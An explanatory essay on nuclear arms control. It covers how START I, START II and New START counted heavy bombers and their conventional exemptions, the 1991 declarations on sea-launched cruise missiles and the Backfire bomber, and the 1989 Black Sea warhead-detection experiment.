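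The treaty needed a separate rule for cruise missiles because a bomber's category depended on which missiles it could carry. Under Article III(9)(f), if a party had first flight-tested any missile of a type from a heavy bomber on or before 31 December 1988, every long-range ALCM of that type counted as nuclear, even with a conventional warhead. A conventionally armed AGM-86B, the main American nuclear ALCM, would therefore still have counted as nuclear. For types first tested after that date, a conventional missile was exempt from its first flight onward if it was distinguishable from the nuclear ones, and counted as nuclear if it was not. The American Tacit Rainbow, which the Pentagon had cancelled by the time of signature, would have qualified for the exemption because its first flight from a heavy bomber came after the cut-off.

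The commentary does not explain why the negotiators picked the end of 1988. The reason is probably that engineers had designed the older missiles without a treaty in mind, so nuclear and conventional versions shared a body, whereas designers of later missiles could make the versions look different. The definition of an ALCM contains an earlier date, 31 December 1986, and the reason for that date is on record. The United States chose it so that the Tomahawk, a sea-launched missile that had once been launched from an aircraft, would not count as an ALCM under the treaty.

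### Limits on the exempt bombers

Even a bomber that was easy to recognise as conventional might be converted back to a nuclear role, so the treaty also limited the number, age and location of these bombers.

The treaty limited each party to a combined total of 75 conventional bombers, training bombers and former heavy bombers, which capped the reserve it could build up outside the central limits. In the worst case, if the United States had 75 conventional bombers and refitted each with the maximum of 20 cruise missiles, it would have added 1,500 warheads, a quarter of the 6,000 that the treaty allowed. Without the cap, the reserve could have been as large as a country's bomber fleet.

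Only a bomber type that had first reached an air base more than ten years earlier could qualify as conventional. The Soviet Union feared that the United States would declare its newest bomber, the stealthy B-2, conventional and so remove it from the count. In September 1990 American negotiators stated formally that a newer conventional bomber would be treated as a nuclear bomber without cruise missiles and count as one warhead. The first B-2 reached its base in December 1993, so no B-2 could have become exempt before the end of 2003.

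The remaining conditions concerned bases and weapons:

- Bombers with long-range nuclear ALCMs, bombers with other nuclear weapons and conventional bombers had to have separate air bases.
- The parties could not keep long-range nuclear ALCMs at the bases of the other two kinds.
- Stores of nuclear weapons for heavy bombers had to be at least 100 kilometres from any base for conventional heavy bombers.
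- A party could not turn a conventional heavy bomber back into a nuclear one.

The 100-kilometre rule was less strict than it sounds. The United States regarded it as having "little practical effect" and accepted it because the Soviet Union wanted bombers to have a counterpart to the rules that kept spare ICBMs away from silos. The two governments did not list the weapon stores in their shared database, the treaty contained no specific means of checking the distance, and nuclear weapons for other kinds of aircraft could be kept within the 100 kilometres. A lorry could also cover the distance in two hours. Separate bases were more useful because inspectors could identify a violation by finding a nuclear cruise missile at a base where none was allowed, without having to judge what any particular aircraft could carry.

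### Attachment joints, the TSSAM and the B-2

The scheme assumed that a bomber's equipment would show what weapons it was for, but on American bombers it often did not. Long-range cruise missiles hang from fittings on the wings and fuselage called attachment joints. FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of Declarations and Statements Associated with the Treaty*, another part of the US government's commentary, explains that the two countries built these differently. The Soviet Union said that its joints were specific to one weapon, so a joint for nuclear cruise missiles showed that the aircraft was a nuclear cruise-missile carrier. The United States used "universal attachment joints" that held several kinds of nuclear and conventional weapons, and put them on other aircraft as well as on heavy bombers, so finding one on an American bomber did not show which category the bomber belonged to.

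The two governments recorded the dimensions of the joints and the distances between them in their database. In a formal statement, the United States said that these figures were meant only to help calculate how many missiles a bomber could carry, and were unsuitable for telling a nuclear cruise-missile carrier from another bomber. The Soviet Union largely accepted this for American aircraft but maintained that a country could still choose to use joints to distinguish its own bombers.

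In June 1991, a few weeks before the signing, the press reported that the United States was developing a conventional cruise missile, the Tri-Service Standoff Attack Missile (TSSAM), and the American delegation gave the Soviet side a copy of the Air Force's press release as a courtesy. The Soviet negotiators replied that conventional cruise missiles could serve as cover for nuclear ones. The TSSAM would hang from universal joints, which both the B-52 and the B-2 had. If the Air Force tested it from a B-2, crews would practice carrying and releasing cruise missiles from an aircraft that counted as one warhead, and the B-2 might later carry nuclear ones.

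On 27 July, four days before the signing, the two sides exchanged statements. The United States said that the TSSAM was a conventional, short-range missile unrelated to the treaty, and that carrying it would not change the B-2's status.

The American answer was legally sound because the treaty's rules on ALCMs began at a range of 600 kilometres, and the TSSAM's range was shorter. The Soviet worry was still reasonable on engineering grounds. A joint that holds one large missile will hold another of similar size and weight, and a test with a conventional missile can establish most of what a crew would need to know about releasing a nuclear one. Nuclear missiles would still have required suitable wiring, software and crew training, but these are harder for an inspector to see than a joint on a wing. The Pentagon cancelled the TSSAM in 1994, before it entered service, so we don't know how the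 dispute would have developed.

The negotiators classified the B-2 by its flight-test record instead of its equipment. Under Article III(9)(e), a bomber type did not count as a cruise-missile carrier until an aircraft of that type had flight-tested a long-range nuclear ALCM. Until then the B-2 was also exempt from exhibitions and inspections, which mattered to the United States because it wanted to protect its stealth technology. In return, the United States made a politically binding unilateral statement, negotiated word by word with the Soviet side. It said it had no plans to equip deployed B-2s for long-range nuclear ALCMs until it had flight-tested such a missile from a B-2, and that the usual requirements would apply after a test. Any future Soviet bomber that had never tested these missiles would get the same treatment.

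A flight test is a reasonable trigger, because an air force is unlikely to rely on a nuclear missile that it has never released from the aircraft that would carry it. But the Soviet Union could not inspect a B-2 to confirm that its equipment was what the United States said it was, so it had to rely on watching American test ranges and on an American promise.

### START II and the conventional role

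START II, which Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed in January 1993, counted nuclear bombers more strictly than START I and made the conventional exemption much easier to obtain.

Article IV, which Massimo reprints in full in *START II*, abolished the discounts. Each bomber counted as the number of nuclear weapons its type or variant was actually equipped to carry, whether cruise missiles, short-range missiles or bombs. Each government would record that number for each type and show the other side one aircraft to prove it. A fleet of nuclear bombers would therefore use up much of the 3,500-warhead limit.

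Each country could escape the expense by "reorienting" up to 100 bombers to a conventional role, on these terms:

- The bomber had to come from the category equipped for nuclear weapons other than long-range ALCMs, and could never have counted as a carrier of those missiles.
- The owner gave 90 days' notice. It did not have to alter the aircraft's nuclear equipment under any conversion procedure.
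- Reoriented bombers had separate bases from nuclear ones, at least 100 kilometres from nuclear stores for heavy bombers.
- They flew only conventional missions, stayed out of nuclear exercises, and had crews who did not train for nuclear missions.
- They differed from other bombers of their type in ways that both national technical means and inspectors could observe. Where a country reoriented only part of a type, it showed one aircraft in the open to demonstrate the difference.

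The United States had built 100 B-1s and had declared none of them carriers of long-range nuclear ALCMs, so the terms would have covered the whole B-1 fleet.

START II required the external differences between conventional and nuclear bombers to be visible from space, which START I did not. It also let the owner return a reoriented bomber to a nuclear role after another 90 days' notice, whereas START I never allowed a conventional bomber to become nuclear again. The owner could do this only once per bomber, because it could not reorient the same aircraft to a conventional role a second time. A returned bomber had to look different both from bombers still in the conventional role and from those that had never left the nuclear one.

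The exempt bomber therefore differed from a nuclear one mostly in its use, that is, where it was based, what its crew practised and what its owner had announced. Inspectors could check the base and the external marking, but could not easily check what a crew had rehearsed in a simulator. The negotiators seem to have judged that 90 days' warning and a cap of 100 were enough protection against a bomber that still had its nuclear equipment.

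These aircraft would still have counted under START I as one deployed bomber and one warhead each, because their owner had not converted them.

The rule never took effect. Russia's parliament ratified START II only in April 2000 and attached conditions linked to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In June 2002, a day after the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II.

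### New START and a worked example

New START simplified these rules by counting one warhead per bomber, which ended the distinction between cruise-missile carriers and other nuclear bombers (Article III, in the text held by NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation). According to a Congressional Research Service report, the limit of 700 covers heavy bombers only if they are deployed and equipped for nuclear armaments. An owner could remove a bomber from the count by converting it under the treaty's protocol, using procedures that the report describes as far less demanding than those of START I. New START also dropped the cap of 75 and set no limit on the number of conventional heavy bombers. The US Air Force used these rules to take the B-1B and part of the B-52H fleet out of the count.

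Consider a country with 230 heavy bombers: 100 with long-range nuclear ALCMs, 90 with other nuclear weapons, and 40 conventional ones that meet each treaty's requirements.

| | START I: warheads | START I: deployed missiles and bombers | New START: warheads | New START: deployed missiles and bombers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with nuclear ALCMs | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 90 with other nuclear weapons | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
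| 40 conventional | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,090 | 190 | 190 | 190 |
| Share of the treaty's limit | 18.2% | 11.9% | 12.3% | 27.1% |

Neither total includes the 40 conventional bombers, but START I still limited them. They would have used 40 of the 75 exemptions it allowed, and they had to be of a type more than ten years old. New START counted only bombers equipped for nuclear armaments, which excluded the 40 from both its total here and its limit of 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers.

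If inspectors could not have told the 40 conventional bombers from the cruise-missile carriers, and all 140 had been of one type, the START I total would have risen by 400 warheads, to 1,490. If the 40 had counted as nuclear under New START, the warhead total would have risen by only 40, to 230, but they would also have taken 40 of the 700 places for missiles and bombers, or 5.7 per cent. In a case like this, the exemption mainly saved warheads under START I and places under New START.

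The change also weakened the temptation to cheat on warheads. A country that passed off 40 nuclear cruise-missile carriers as conventional would have kept 400 warheads out of the count under START I and 40 under New START. The military advantage would have been the same under either treaty, since the 40 bombers could carry up to 800 weapons at 20 each.

START II would have counted this fleet far more strictly. If the 100 bombers had carried 20 weapons each and the 90 had carried 16, they would have used 3,440 of the 3,500 warheads allowed, leaving 60 for missiles. Counting the other 40 at 16 each would have taken the total to 4,080, which is over the limit even without missiles. This explains why the article that set the stricter count also included the option to reorient 100 bombers.

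### Does one warhead per bomber undercount?

Hans Kristensen, who follows nuclear forces for the Federation of American Scientists, called the New START counting rule "fake" when the White House announced it in March 2010. He estimated that the United States then deployed about 2,100 strategic warheads and Russia about 2,600. Under the rule, these would count as 1,650 and 1,740, leaving some 1,310 warheads uncounted, more than all the other nuclear-armed countries had combined. The 36 bombers at the Russian base at Engels would count as 36 weapons, though hundreds might be stored there.

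He compared New START with the Moscow Treaty of 2002, which limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads. Under the Moscow Treaty, the United States had counted bomber weapons that were loaded on aircraft or stored at bomber bases, and it had moved many to central storage to comply. Under New START, the number of weapons at a base no longer mattered. New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement* similarly criticized the claim that the treaty cut warheads by a third. Measured from the lower end of the Moscow range, the cut was 150 warheads, less than nine per cent, and because of the bomber rule there might be no real cut at all.

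*Some Thoughts on the Bomber Counting Rule* (2010), from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, replied within days that even one warhead per bomber is too many if "deployed" means loaded and ready. It added that American arms control policy had favoured bombers for about 40 years, because they take longer to arrive than missiles and can turn back, and that START I had also undercounted their weapons. It argued that Russia could gain little from the rule, since satellites could count its bombers, 15 years of START I had shown what they could carry, and the United States had more of them.

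The reply is persuasive about bombers alone, because a stored bomb that must be taken by trailer to an aircraft and then flown for hours is a poor weapon for a surprise attack. It is less persuasive about the treaty as a whole. The limit of 1,550 warheads had no sub-limits, so bomber warheads that did not count toward it left room for more warheads on missiles. As Kristensen pointed out, a rule justified by the slowness of bombers could therefore increase the number of fast weapons.

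The low figure also reflected a dispute over inspections, not just a preference for bombers. According to Kristensen, the United States wanted to count the actual weapons at bomber bases, but Russia refused to let inspectors into the storage bunkers. The Center agrees that Russia refused but is unsure why. Russia may have objected to the inspections themselves or wanted to keep treating stored weapons as not deployed. Without access to the bunkers, any number would have been arbitrary.

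Kristensen asked why the negotiators had not counted each nuclear bomber as ten warheads, as in START I, or twelve, a medium load. Part of the reason is that a higher count would have used up much more of the treaty's limit of 1,550 warheads. The American plan of 400 ICBMs and 240 SLBMs left room for 60 nuclear bombers, which took up 60 warheads when counted as one each but would have taken up 720 at twelve each. The United States would then have had to take several hundred warheads off its missiles, give up most of its nuclear bombers, or ask for a higher limit.

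## Leaving a system out of the treaty and exchanging declarations

Neither the rule for ballistic missiles nor the rule for bombers suited long-range SLCMs. If START I had counted every SLCM, it would have included conventional Tomahawks, which made up most of the about 4,000 Tomahawks the US Navy planned to buy. If it had exempted conventional SLCMs, inspectors would have had to tell them from nuclear ones, which looked nearly alike.

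Counting launchers would not have helped much either. A silo holds only an ICBM, but the tubes that fire Tomahawks from submarines also fire torpedoes, and the launch cells on destroyers also hold anti-aircraft missiles. In *Monitoring Limits on Sea-Launched Cruise Missiles* (1992), the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, considered a rule that would count every ship of a given class as carrying a fixed number of nuclear missiles. Satellites could have counted the ships, but there was no sensible number of missiles to attribute to each, because usually only a very small fraction of a ship's cruise missiles would be nuclear. The Navy planned to equip about 190 ships and submarines for Tomahawks. If each had counted as carrying ten nuclear missiles, together they would have used up 1,900 of the 6,000 warheads that START I allowed, even if most of the vessels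 carried none.

### The argument over limits

In December 1987 President Ronald Reagan and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev promised to look for a mutually acceptable way to limit nuclear SLCMs. Two months later the Soviet negotiators proposed a limit of 1,000 long-range SLCMs on each side, no more than 400 of them nuclear. This would have cut the number of conventional Tomahawks the US Navy planned by more than half. The United States refused any limit on conventional missiles and said that nobody could verify a limit on nuclear ones.

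The Office of Technology Assessment found no definitive explanation for the Soviet Union's insistence but listed several possible ones. Low-flying missiles threatened to make an expensive Soviet air defence system useless. The United States was ahead in the technology, so the gap was likely to widen. Submarines might also launch the missiles close to the Soviet coast, leaving little time to react.

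Theodore Postol, a weapons specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in a September 1989 newspaper article, *In Soviet Arms Talks, U.S. Takes Troubling Stance on ‘Stealth’ Missiles*, that the United States had as much to fear from SLCMs as the Soviet Union did. American early-warning systems could not detect SLCMs in flight, he wrote, so one Soviet submarine off the American coast could launch tens of them and destroy most of the bomber force on the ground. An American submarine off northern Russia could do the same to Soviet bomber bases and early-warning radars. In *Long-range nuclear cruise missiles and stability* (1992), George Lewis and Postol similarly concluded that neither country's air surveillance could reliably warn of a cruise missile attack.

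Postol conceded that such an attack was unlikely, since a submarine might need days or weeks to get into position. But he argued that military planners would take the threat seriously and spend heavily to counter it. He compared the SLCM to the multiple-warhead missile. In talks around 1970, the United States failed to stop the Soviet Union from deploying such missiles, partly because it was testing its own. By the 1980s, it feared that the Soviet missiles could destroy its silos.

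The American officials who opposed limits thought nuclear SLCMs made war less likely. Linton Brooks, a Navy captain who directed arms control on the National Security Council staff, argued in the journal *International Security* in the winter of 1988–89 that the missiles added to the nuclear reserve, were spread over many ships that the Soviet Union could not target, and were unsuitable for a first strike. In the same issue Vice Admiral Henry Mustin called the missile "more than a bargaining chip". The phrase alluded to its origins in 1972, when Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked Congress to fund a new naval cruise missile, reportedly to have something to trade in arms talks. Rose Gottemoeller, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation and later the chief American negotiator of New START, argued for seeking workable limits.

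Admiral Carlisle Trost, the head of the Navy, replied to Postol in a letter to the same newspaper (*U.S. Stance on 'Stealth' Missiles*). He called the SLCM a theatre weapon, meant for use within one region, rather than a strategic one. It also helped offset the larger Soviet armies in Europe, which was one reason the Joint Chiefs of Staff had accepted the loss of ground-launched missiles under the INF Treaty. By then the Soviet Union was proposing to limit only nuclear missiles with ranges above 600 kilometres, along with the kinds of ships that could carry them. Trost objected that this would restrict the Tomahawk but not most of the shorter-range Soviet missiles, which were designed to attack American aircraft carriers.

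Trost was right that the Soviet proposal was lopsided, but the claim that SLCMs were not strategic is harder to defend. START I did not define "strategic", and the American commentary on the treaty explains it as referring in general to forces of intercontinental range. Yet the treaty counted submarine-launched ballistic missiles with ranges above 600 kilometres, and it counted air-launched cruise missiles above the same range through the bombers that carried them. A nuclear Tomahawk could fly about 2,500 kilometres from a submarine that could sail to the Soviet coast. The American position makes more sense as a refusal to let a nuclear treaty restrict the conventional Navy, which the Office of Technology Assessment reported many analysts saw as the greatest potential drawback of limits. This drawback became more obvious in January and February 1991, when the Navy fired nearly 300 conventional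 Tomahawks at Iraq.

The verification argument dates back at least to 1984, when members of Congress dropped a proposed moratorium on nuclear Tomahawks, saying that no reliable means existed to verify the presence, range or warhead of sea-launched cruise missiles. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Uncontrollable Tomahawk* (1985) reprints their explanation. An article published by the Naval Submarine League, an association of submarine supporters, argued that even if each navy let inspectors aboard its submarines, which the author opposed, a missile that was conventional during the inspection might be nuclear later.

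Postol thought that monitors at loading docks and occasional inspections of ships could solve the problem. The Soviet Union had proposed something similar, but the American negotiators were unwilling to discuss it. *Limiting SLCMs*, an article in *Arms Control Today*, called this refusal "ill-advised" and urged the new George H. W. Bush administration to explore the verification schemes that specialists had developed.

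Bush and Gorbachev settled the dispute in Washington on 1 June 1990. They agreed that START I would not limit SLCMs, and that each country would instead make its own declaration of what it planned to deploy.

### The declarations of 31 July 1991

The two governments exchanged the declarations in Moscow on the day they signed the treaty. The texts, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Joint Statements* (1991) reproduces, are nearly identical and contain these promises:

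- Yearly forecasts. When the treaty entered into force, and every year after that, each government would tell the other the maximum number of nuclear SLCMs it planned to deploy in each of the next five years. It could revise the forecasts annually, so a government that forecast 300 missiles for 1994 could raise or lower that number in 1993.
- A ceiling. Neither side would declare more than 880 deployed missiles in any year. "Deployed" meant aboard a ship or submarine, so the declarations did not restrict how many nuclear SLCMs a country could build and keep in storage.
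- Range and warhead. The declarations applied only to nuclear missiles with ranges above 600 kilometres, and left conventional missiles out entirely.
- Shorter-range missiles. Each government would confidentially tell the other every year how many nuclear SLCMs with ranges between 300 and 600 kilometres it had deployed. These did not count toward the 880.
- Ships. Each government would confidentially list the types of ship and submarine that could carry nuclear SLCMs.
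- Multiple warheads. Neither would produce or deploy an SLCM with two or more nuclear weapons. Neither had any.
- Verification. The two governments would keep looking for acceptable and effective ways to verify limits.

The range thresholds were a compromise. The United States wanted the declarations to include missiles with ranges below 600 kilometres, because these could hit targets on the American coast. The Soviet Union, which had many types of short-range nuclear SLCM, preferred a 600-kilometre cut-off and cited an earlier agreement. According to the US government's commentary (FAS copy), only the Soviet Union had nuclear SLCMs in the 300–600 kilometre range, so only the United States gained information from the confidential exchange.

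According to the same commentary, the ceiling of 880 was larger than any American inventory of these missiles, existing or planned. The Navy's most ambitious plan had been for 758 nuclear Tomahawks. The Office of Technology Assessment judged the ceiling too high to constrain either side's programme.

The promise on verification also committed the United States to little. According to the commentary, the United States would reassess its position if someone found an effective method of verification, but would not necessarily change it. Nobody had found one, and the two governments were not discussing the subject.

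### What "politically binding" meant

According to the American commentary, the other party has a right to enforce a legally binding promise but not a political one. There are no rules on how to comply with a political promise, change it or withdraw from it, and a government can give it up without legal penalty. Until it does, the other side has "every reason to be concerned about compliance", and may respond politically to a breach, for instance by protesting or by abandoning its own promise.

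To leave START I itself, a party had to give six months' notice and explain which extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. A government that wanted to deploy 1,000 nuclear SLCMs could have announced the plan at any time without breaching the treaty.

Under Section 33 of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act, the government could not "obligate" the United States to limit its armaments except by a treaty or an act of Congress. The administration reasoned that the American declaration, as a political promise, did not obligate the country in this sense and so did not need the Senate's consent. It sent the declarations to the Senate only for information. By this reasoning, the declaration avoided a vote only because the United States remained legally free to break it.

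Congress had some reason to dislike this method. In a report on unilateral arms reductions, the Congressional Research Service (2001) noted that the Senate has a constitutional role in approving treaties but would have none in approving informal agreements. Senate approval can take years and may fail, but it commits the legislature as well as the president. The process also lets senators question officials about how they would detect cheating.

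A weapon left out of START I could still be covered by more than a political promise. The treaty also left out 37 Soviet naval aircraft of a type called Bear D, which shared an airframe with a Soviet heavy bomber. The two governments exchanged legally binding letters about these aircraft, in which the Soviet Union gave assurances that they were equipped only for maritime operations, accepted restrictions on where it based them, and agreed to exhibit them to American inspectors. The SLCM declarations did not provide for such exhibitions or inspections.

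### The Backfire bomber

The Soviet Union made a second political declaration on the same day, about the Tu-22M bomber, which NATO called the Backfire. The United States wanted it to count as a heavy bomber, but Moscow had maintained since the negotiations of the 1970s that it was a medium bomber for regional missions. Its range fell between those of medium and heavy bombers, and whether it could serve as a heavy bomber depended largely on whether tankers could refuel it in flight.

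The two sides agreed to leave the Backfire out of START I in return for two Soviet promises. The Soviet Union would not give the aircraft an intercontinental capability in any way, including by in-flight refuelling. It would also keep to separate limits of 300 Backfires in its air force and 200 in its navy.

These limits did not force any cuts either, since Soviet factories built only about 500 Backfires before production ended in the early 1990s. But the United States could check this declaration much more easily than the one on SLCMs. It could count Backfires on their airfields by satellite and look for refuelling equipment, which is on the outside of an aircraft. Soviet analysts could have learned almost nothing about the number of nuclear Tomahawks by counting the ships that carried them.

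The Backfire's category depended on its range and the SLCM's on its warhead. A declaration was therefore much stronger for the Backfire, because the other government could estimate the bomber's range itself and contradict a false declaration.

### The withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991, eight weeks after the exchange in Moscow, Bush announced that the United States would remove all tactical nuclear weapons, meaning those intended for shorter-range or regional use, from its surface ships and attack submarines. The order covered nuclear Tomahawks, the nuclear bombs on aircraft carriers and nuclear depth charges. Bush expected the Soviet Union to do the same but did not make the American withdrawal conditional on it. Gorbachev announced a matching withdrawal on 5 October.

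The SLCM declarations did not cause this. Neither government had made a yearly forecast, because the first was due only when START I entered into force, in December 1994. The US Navy had finished removing its nuclear Tomahawks by the summer of 1992. The American commentary, written soon after the two announcements, predicted that both countries would declare zero.

Political events are a better explanation. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev. The Warsaw Pact had already dissolved, and Koch's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* describes how Ukraine and the Baltic states were pressing for independence. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that Bush probably acted out of growing concern about who would control Soviet nuclear weapons and whether someone might use them without authority. The concern was mostly about short-range weapons on land. Soviet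 leaders had long wanted limits on American naval nuclear weapons, so Bush may have included these in the package to encourage a matching response.

The withdrawals are also hard to reconcile with the American argument about verification. For years the United States had rejected a limit on nuclear SLCMs because it could not verify one, but it then relied on a Soviet promise to deploy none, with no new means of checking. The office argued that the importance of verification depends on what a cheater could gain. With several thousand strategic warheads left on each side, even a few hundred hidden SLCMs might not be alarming. If both countries later cut their strategic forces much further, the same number would matter more, and the office thought SLCMs would then probably have to come under an explicit agreement.

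Some American analysts told the office that the declarations only set aside, without resolving, a disagreement that would otherwise have prevented START I. Others valued them for reducing the secrecy around the Soviet programme. The first group seems closer to the truth, but setting the disagreement aside was useful. START I cut each country's accountable warheads by more than 40 per cent, and it would have been a mistake to lose these cuts over a missile that made up a small part of either arsenal. The declarations also had a modest, unplanned use after the withdrawals. Bush and Gorbachev had each announced the withdrawals in a speech, which a successor could ignore, while the declarations called for a new written statement every year, covering the next five years, for as long as the treaty lasted.

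The withdrawals were also easy to reverse. Both governments stored their nuclear SLCMs instead of destroying them, and the office estimated that crews could load SLCMs onto a ship in port within hours, while ships at sea might take days or weeks. The withdrawals, like the declarations, left production unrestricted.

### Where nuclear SLCMs stand now

The United States kept its nuclear Tomahawks in storage for almost two decades. A 1994 policy review ended the ability of surface ships to fire them but kept the option for attack submarines. In 2010, shortly after START I and the declarations had expired, the Obama administration decided to retire the nuclear version. New START did not limit SLCMs, and the two governments did not exchange new declarations.

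Russia kept nuclear weapons for its navy and developed new missiles that can carry either kind of warhead. The best known is the Kalibr, a family of cruise missiles whose land-attack version has a range well above 600 kilometres. Russian ships first fired it in combat in October 2015, from the Caspian Sea at targets in Syria, and ships and submarines have fired conventional Kalibrs at Ukraine throughout the war that began in 2022. The US government regards the land-attack Kalibr as dual-capable, along with the Zircon, a much faster naval missile that entered service on a Russian frigate in January 2023. If the 1991 declarations were still in force, Russia would have to declare any nuclear versions aboard its ships but not the conventional ones, and the United States would have the same difficulty telling them apart.

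Washington used the Russian missiles as an argument for building its own nuclear SLCM again. A Heritage Foundation paper says the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of US nuclear policy, recommended the weapon in response to Russia and China building up their regional nuclear forces. Submarines could keep it close to a conflict and hard for an enemy to destroy. Cooper, a professor at the Naval War College, argued in a September 2021 article that it could also help arms control by giving the United States something to trade.

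The history of the first nuclear Tomahawk is not encouraging on this last point. The Navy's leaders resisted trading it away, and the United States then withdrew it without negotiating.

The Carnegie Endowment (2022) questioned the military case for the missile, noting that it could not be built until the early 2030s, that its supporters had not said how many the country needed, and that the United States already had or would soon have other weapons for the same purpose. The Biden administration tried to cancel the programme in 2022, but Congress kept funding it and in late 2023 ordered the Pentagon to have the missile operational by 2034. Congress added about $2 billion in July 2025, and John Maurer, writing in War on the Rocks that September, put the programme's cost at about $10 billion.

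The missile is still in development. The plan was to put it on attack submarines, but in December 2025 President Trump announced a new class of battleship that would carry it too. No American surface ship has carried a nuclear weapon since the withdrawals of 1991 and 1992. Because Bush's announcement was never part of a treaty, the United States could reverse it without notifying Russia or getting the Senate's approval, although Congress would still have to fund the ships.

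## Can an inspector tell a nuclear missile from a conventional one?

The United States kept SLCMs out of START I partly because it considered limits on them "inherently unverifiable", in the words of the official commentary reproduced by FAS. It did not say this about ICBMs, whose warheads inspectors did not have to identify, or about bombers, whose equipment they could examine. A limit that exempted conventional SLCMs would have required inspectors to determine what was inside a sealed missile about six metres long.

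### Why the SLCM was the hard case

The Tomahawk's nuclear, anti-ship and conventional land-attack variants shared an airframe and launchers and differed mostly in the front end, which held the warhead and guidance system. The missile reached its ship in a closed canister, and crews could load it onto a submarine with the gear they used for torpedoes.

Inspectors would also have had no obvious place to check cruise missiles. The Office of Technology Assessment looked for a choke point, a place every missile must pass through on its way into service, and found none. Ballistic missiles have one, because workers join their stages at a few large plants such as Votkinsk. An ordinary lorry can carry cruise missiles out of a building that looks like any other light-industrial site. The US Navy attached nuclear warheads to Tomahawks at its own weapon-handling sites, but a cheater could have done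 the work at another base or even a civilian factory, with some loss of safety and control.

The Navy also had a policy of neither confirming nor denying that a ship had nuclear weapons aboard. This let its ships visit countries that objected to nuclear weapons, and made it harder for terrorists to pick a target. New Zealand had already barred ships that might be carrying them. Inspections would have weakened the policy, because once inspectors had cleared some ships, foreign governments could have drawn conclusions about the rest. The Navy also worried that inspectors aboard a submarine might learn how its builders had made it quiet, how the crew would control damage and what mix of weapons it carried.

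Even the 600-kilometre threshold in the 1991 declarations was hard to check. The Soviet Union could hide a missile's true range by never testing it to the full distance, according to an article published by the Naval Submarine League. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that a navy could also fly a full-range test in loops over an area that satellites had difficulty watching.

### What a warhead gives off

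A nuclear warhead contains several kilograms of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, which emit gamma rays, a penetrating form of radiation like X-rays. The energies of these rays depend on the material. Uranium-235 emits strongly at an energy of 186 kiloelectronvolts (keV) and plutonium-239 at 414 keV, so a detector that measures energy precisely can identify the material as well as detect radiation.

Warheads with plutonium also emit neutrons, mainly from plutonium-240, an impurity in weapons plutonium whose nuclei sometimes split on their own. Natural sources produce few neutrons, and the neutron background usually varies less than the gamma background.

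Both signals spread out in all directions, so a detector twice as far away receives a quarter as much radiation. Material in between also absorbs some of it. Uranium-235's 186 keV gamma rays travel on average about a millimetre through lead, and steel stops gamma rays about half as well as lead does. The detector also registers natural radiation, including some from the steel of the ship, and can find a warhead only where the warhead's radiation stands out from this background.

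Inspectors can also shine gamma rays or X-rays through a missile. Uranium and plutonium absorb them strongly, so a nuclear warhead casts a dark shadow. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this would be a definitive check on the cruise missiles of the time. However, the method needs a radiation source and the owner's cooperation, and it is easier to use on shore than at sea.

### The Black Sea experiment

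In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to carry out joint experiments on verifying limits on sea-launched cruise missiles. According to Cochran (1989), a scientist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, the US government then did nothing to carry them out. He arranged an experiment with Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev. The director of a Soviet weapons laboratory objected strenuously to letting foreigners near a warhead, and Gorbachev reportedly overruled him.

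On 5 July 1989 the two teams met aboard the missile cruiser Slava, anchored off Yalta. The Soviet Navy had emptied 15 of the ship's 16 launch tubes, leaving a nuclear SS-N-12 anti-ship missile in a tube on the open deck. The scientists tried seven kinds of detector while three American congressmen, several reporters and some KGB officers watched.

The American team used a germanium crystal about six centimetres across, which could separate gamma rays of nearly the same energy. Cochran (2011) recalls in *The Black Sea Experiment* that a KGB officer stood over the team to enforce a ten-minute limit. Cochran and his colleague Steve Fetter slipped in "calibration" runs beforehand and collected about 24 minutes of data. *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* (Fetter, Cochran and colleagues, 1990) reports the counts.

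| Position of the detector | Distance from the warhead | Gamma rays per second |
|---|---|---|
| On the loaded launch tube | 0.73 m | 393.2 |
| On the empty tube beside it | 2.94 m | 36.3 |
| On the deck | 27 m | 11.2 |
| Further along the deck | 32 m | 11.1 |

The team estimated the background on the launch tubes at about 22 gamma rays per second, so about 370 per second on the loaded tube came from the warhead. Distance alone would have reduced the warhead's contribution to about 23 per second on the next tube. The detector registered about 14 above background there, probably because steel blocked some of the gamma rays. On the deck, nearly everything the detector registered was background.

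The detector picked up plutonium-239 at 14 different energies and uranium-235 at four. These readings were strong evidence of a warhead because ordinary materials contain almost none of either. A high total radiation reading would have been weaker evidence, since it might have come from ammunition made with depleted uranium.

Fetter and colleagues calculated that ten minutes of counting would have revealed both uranium-235 and plutonium from about 4 metres above the tube. From the side, uranium-235 would have been undetectable beyond 1.5 metres. In front, where the lid gave less shielding, plutonium would have been detectable at 12 metres. Counting all gamma rays would have worked only within 2 to 5 metres, because the background varied by a factor of two over 30 metres of ship. A bigger detector or a longer count would not have helped. Cochran later estimated more cautiously that the detector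 had to be within a metre or so.

The Soviet helicopters did better. Two of them flew slowly past the ship, at about 30 and 80 metres, with a system called Sovietnik ("adviser"). It counted neutrons with tubes of helium-3, a gas that produces an electrical pulse when it absorbs a neutron. Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues (1990), in *The Black Sea Experiment*, divided the ship into ten zones and looked for counts above a threshold that chance fluctuations in the background would rarely exceed. On the nearer pass, the zone with the missile gave 6.9 neutrons per second above background, against a threshold of 2.5. On the farther pass it gave 2.9, barely above the threshold of 2.7. The analysts already knew which zone held the warhead.

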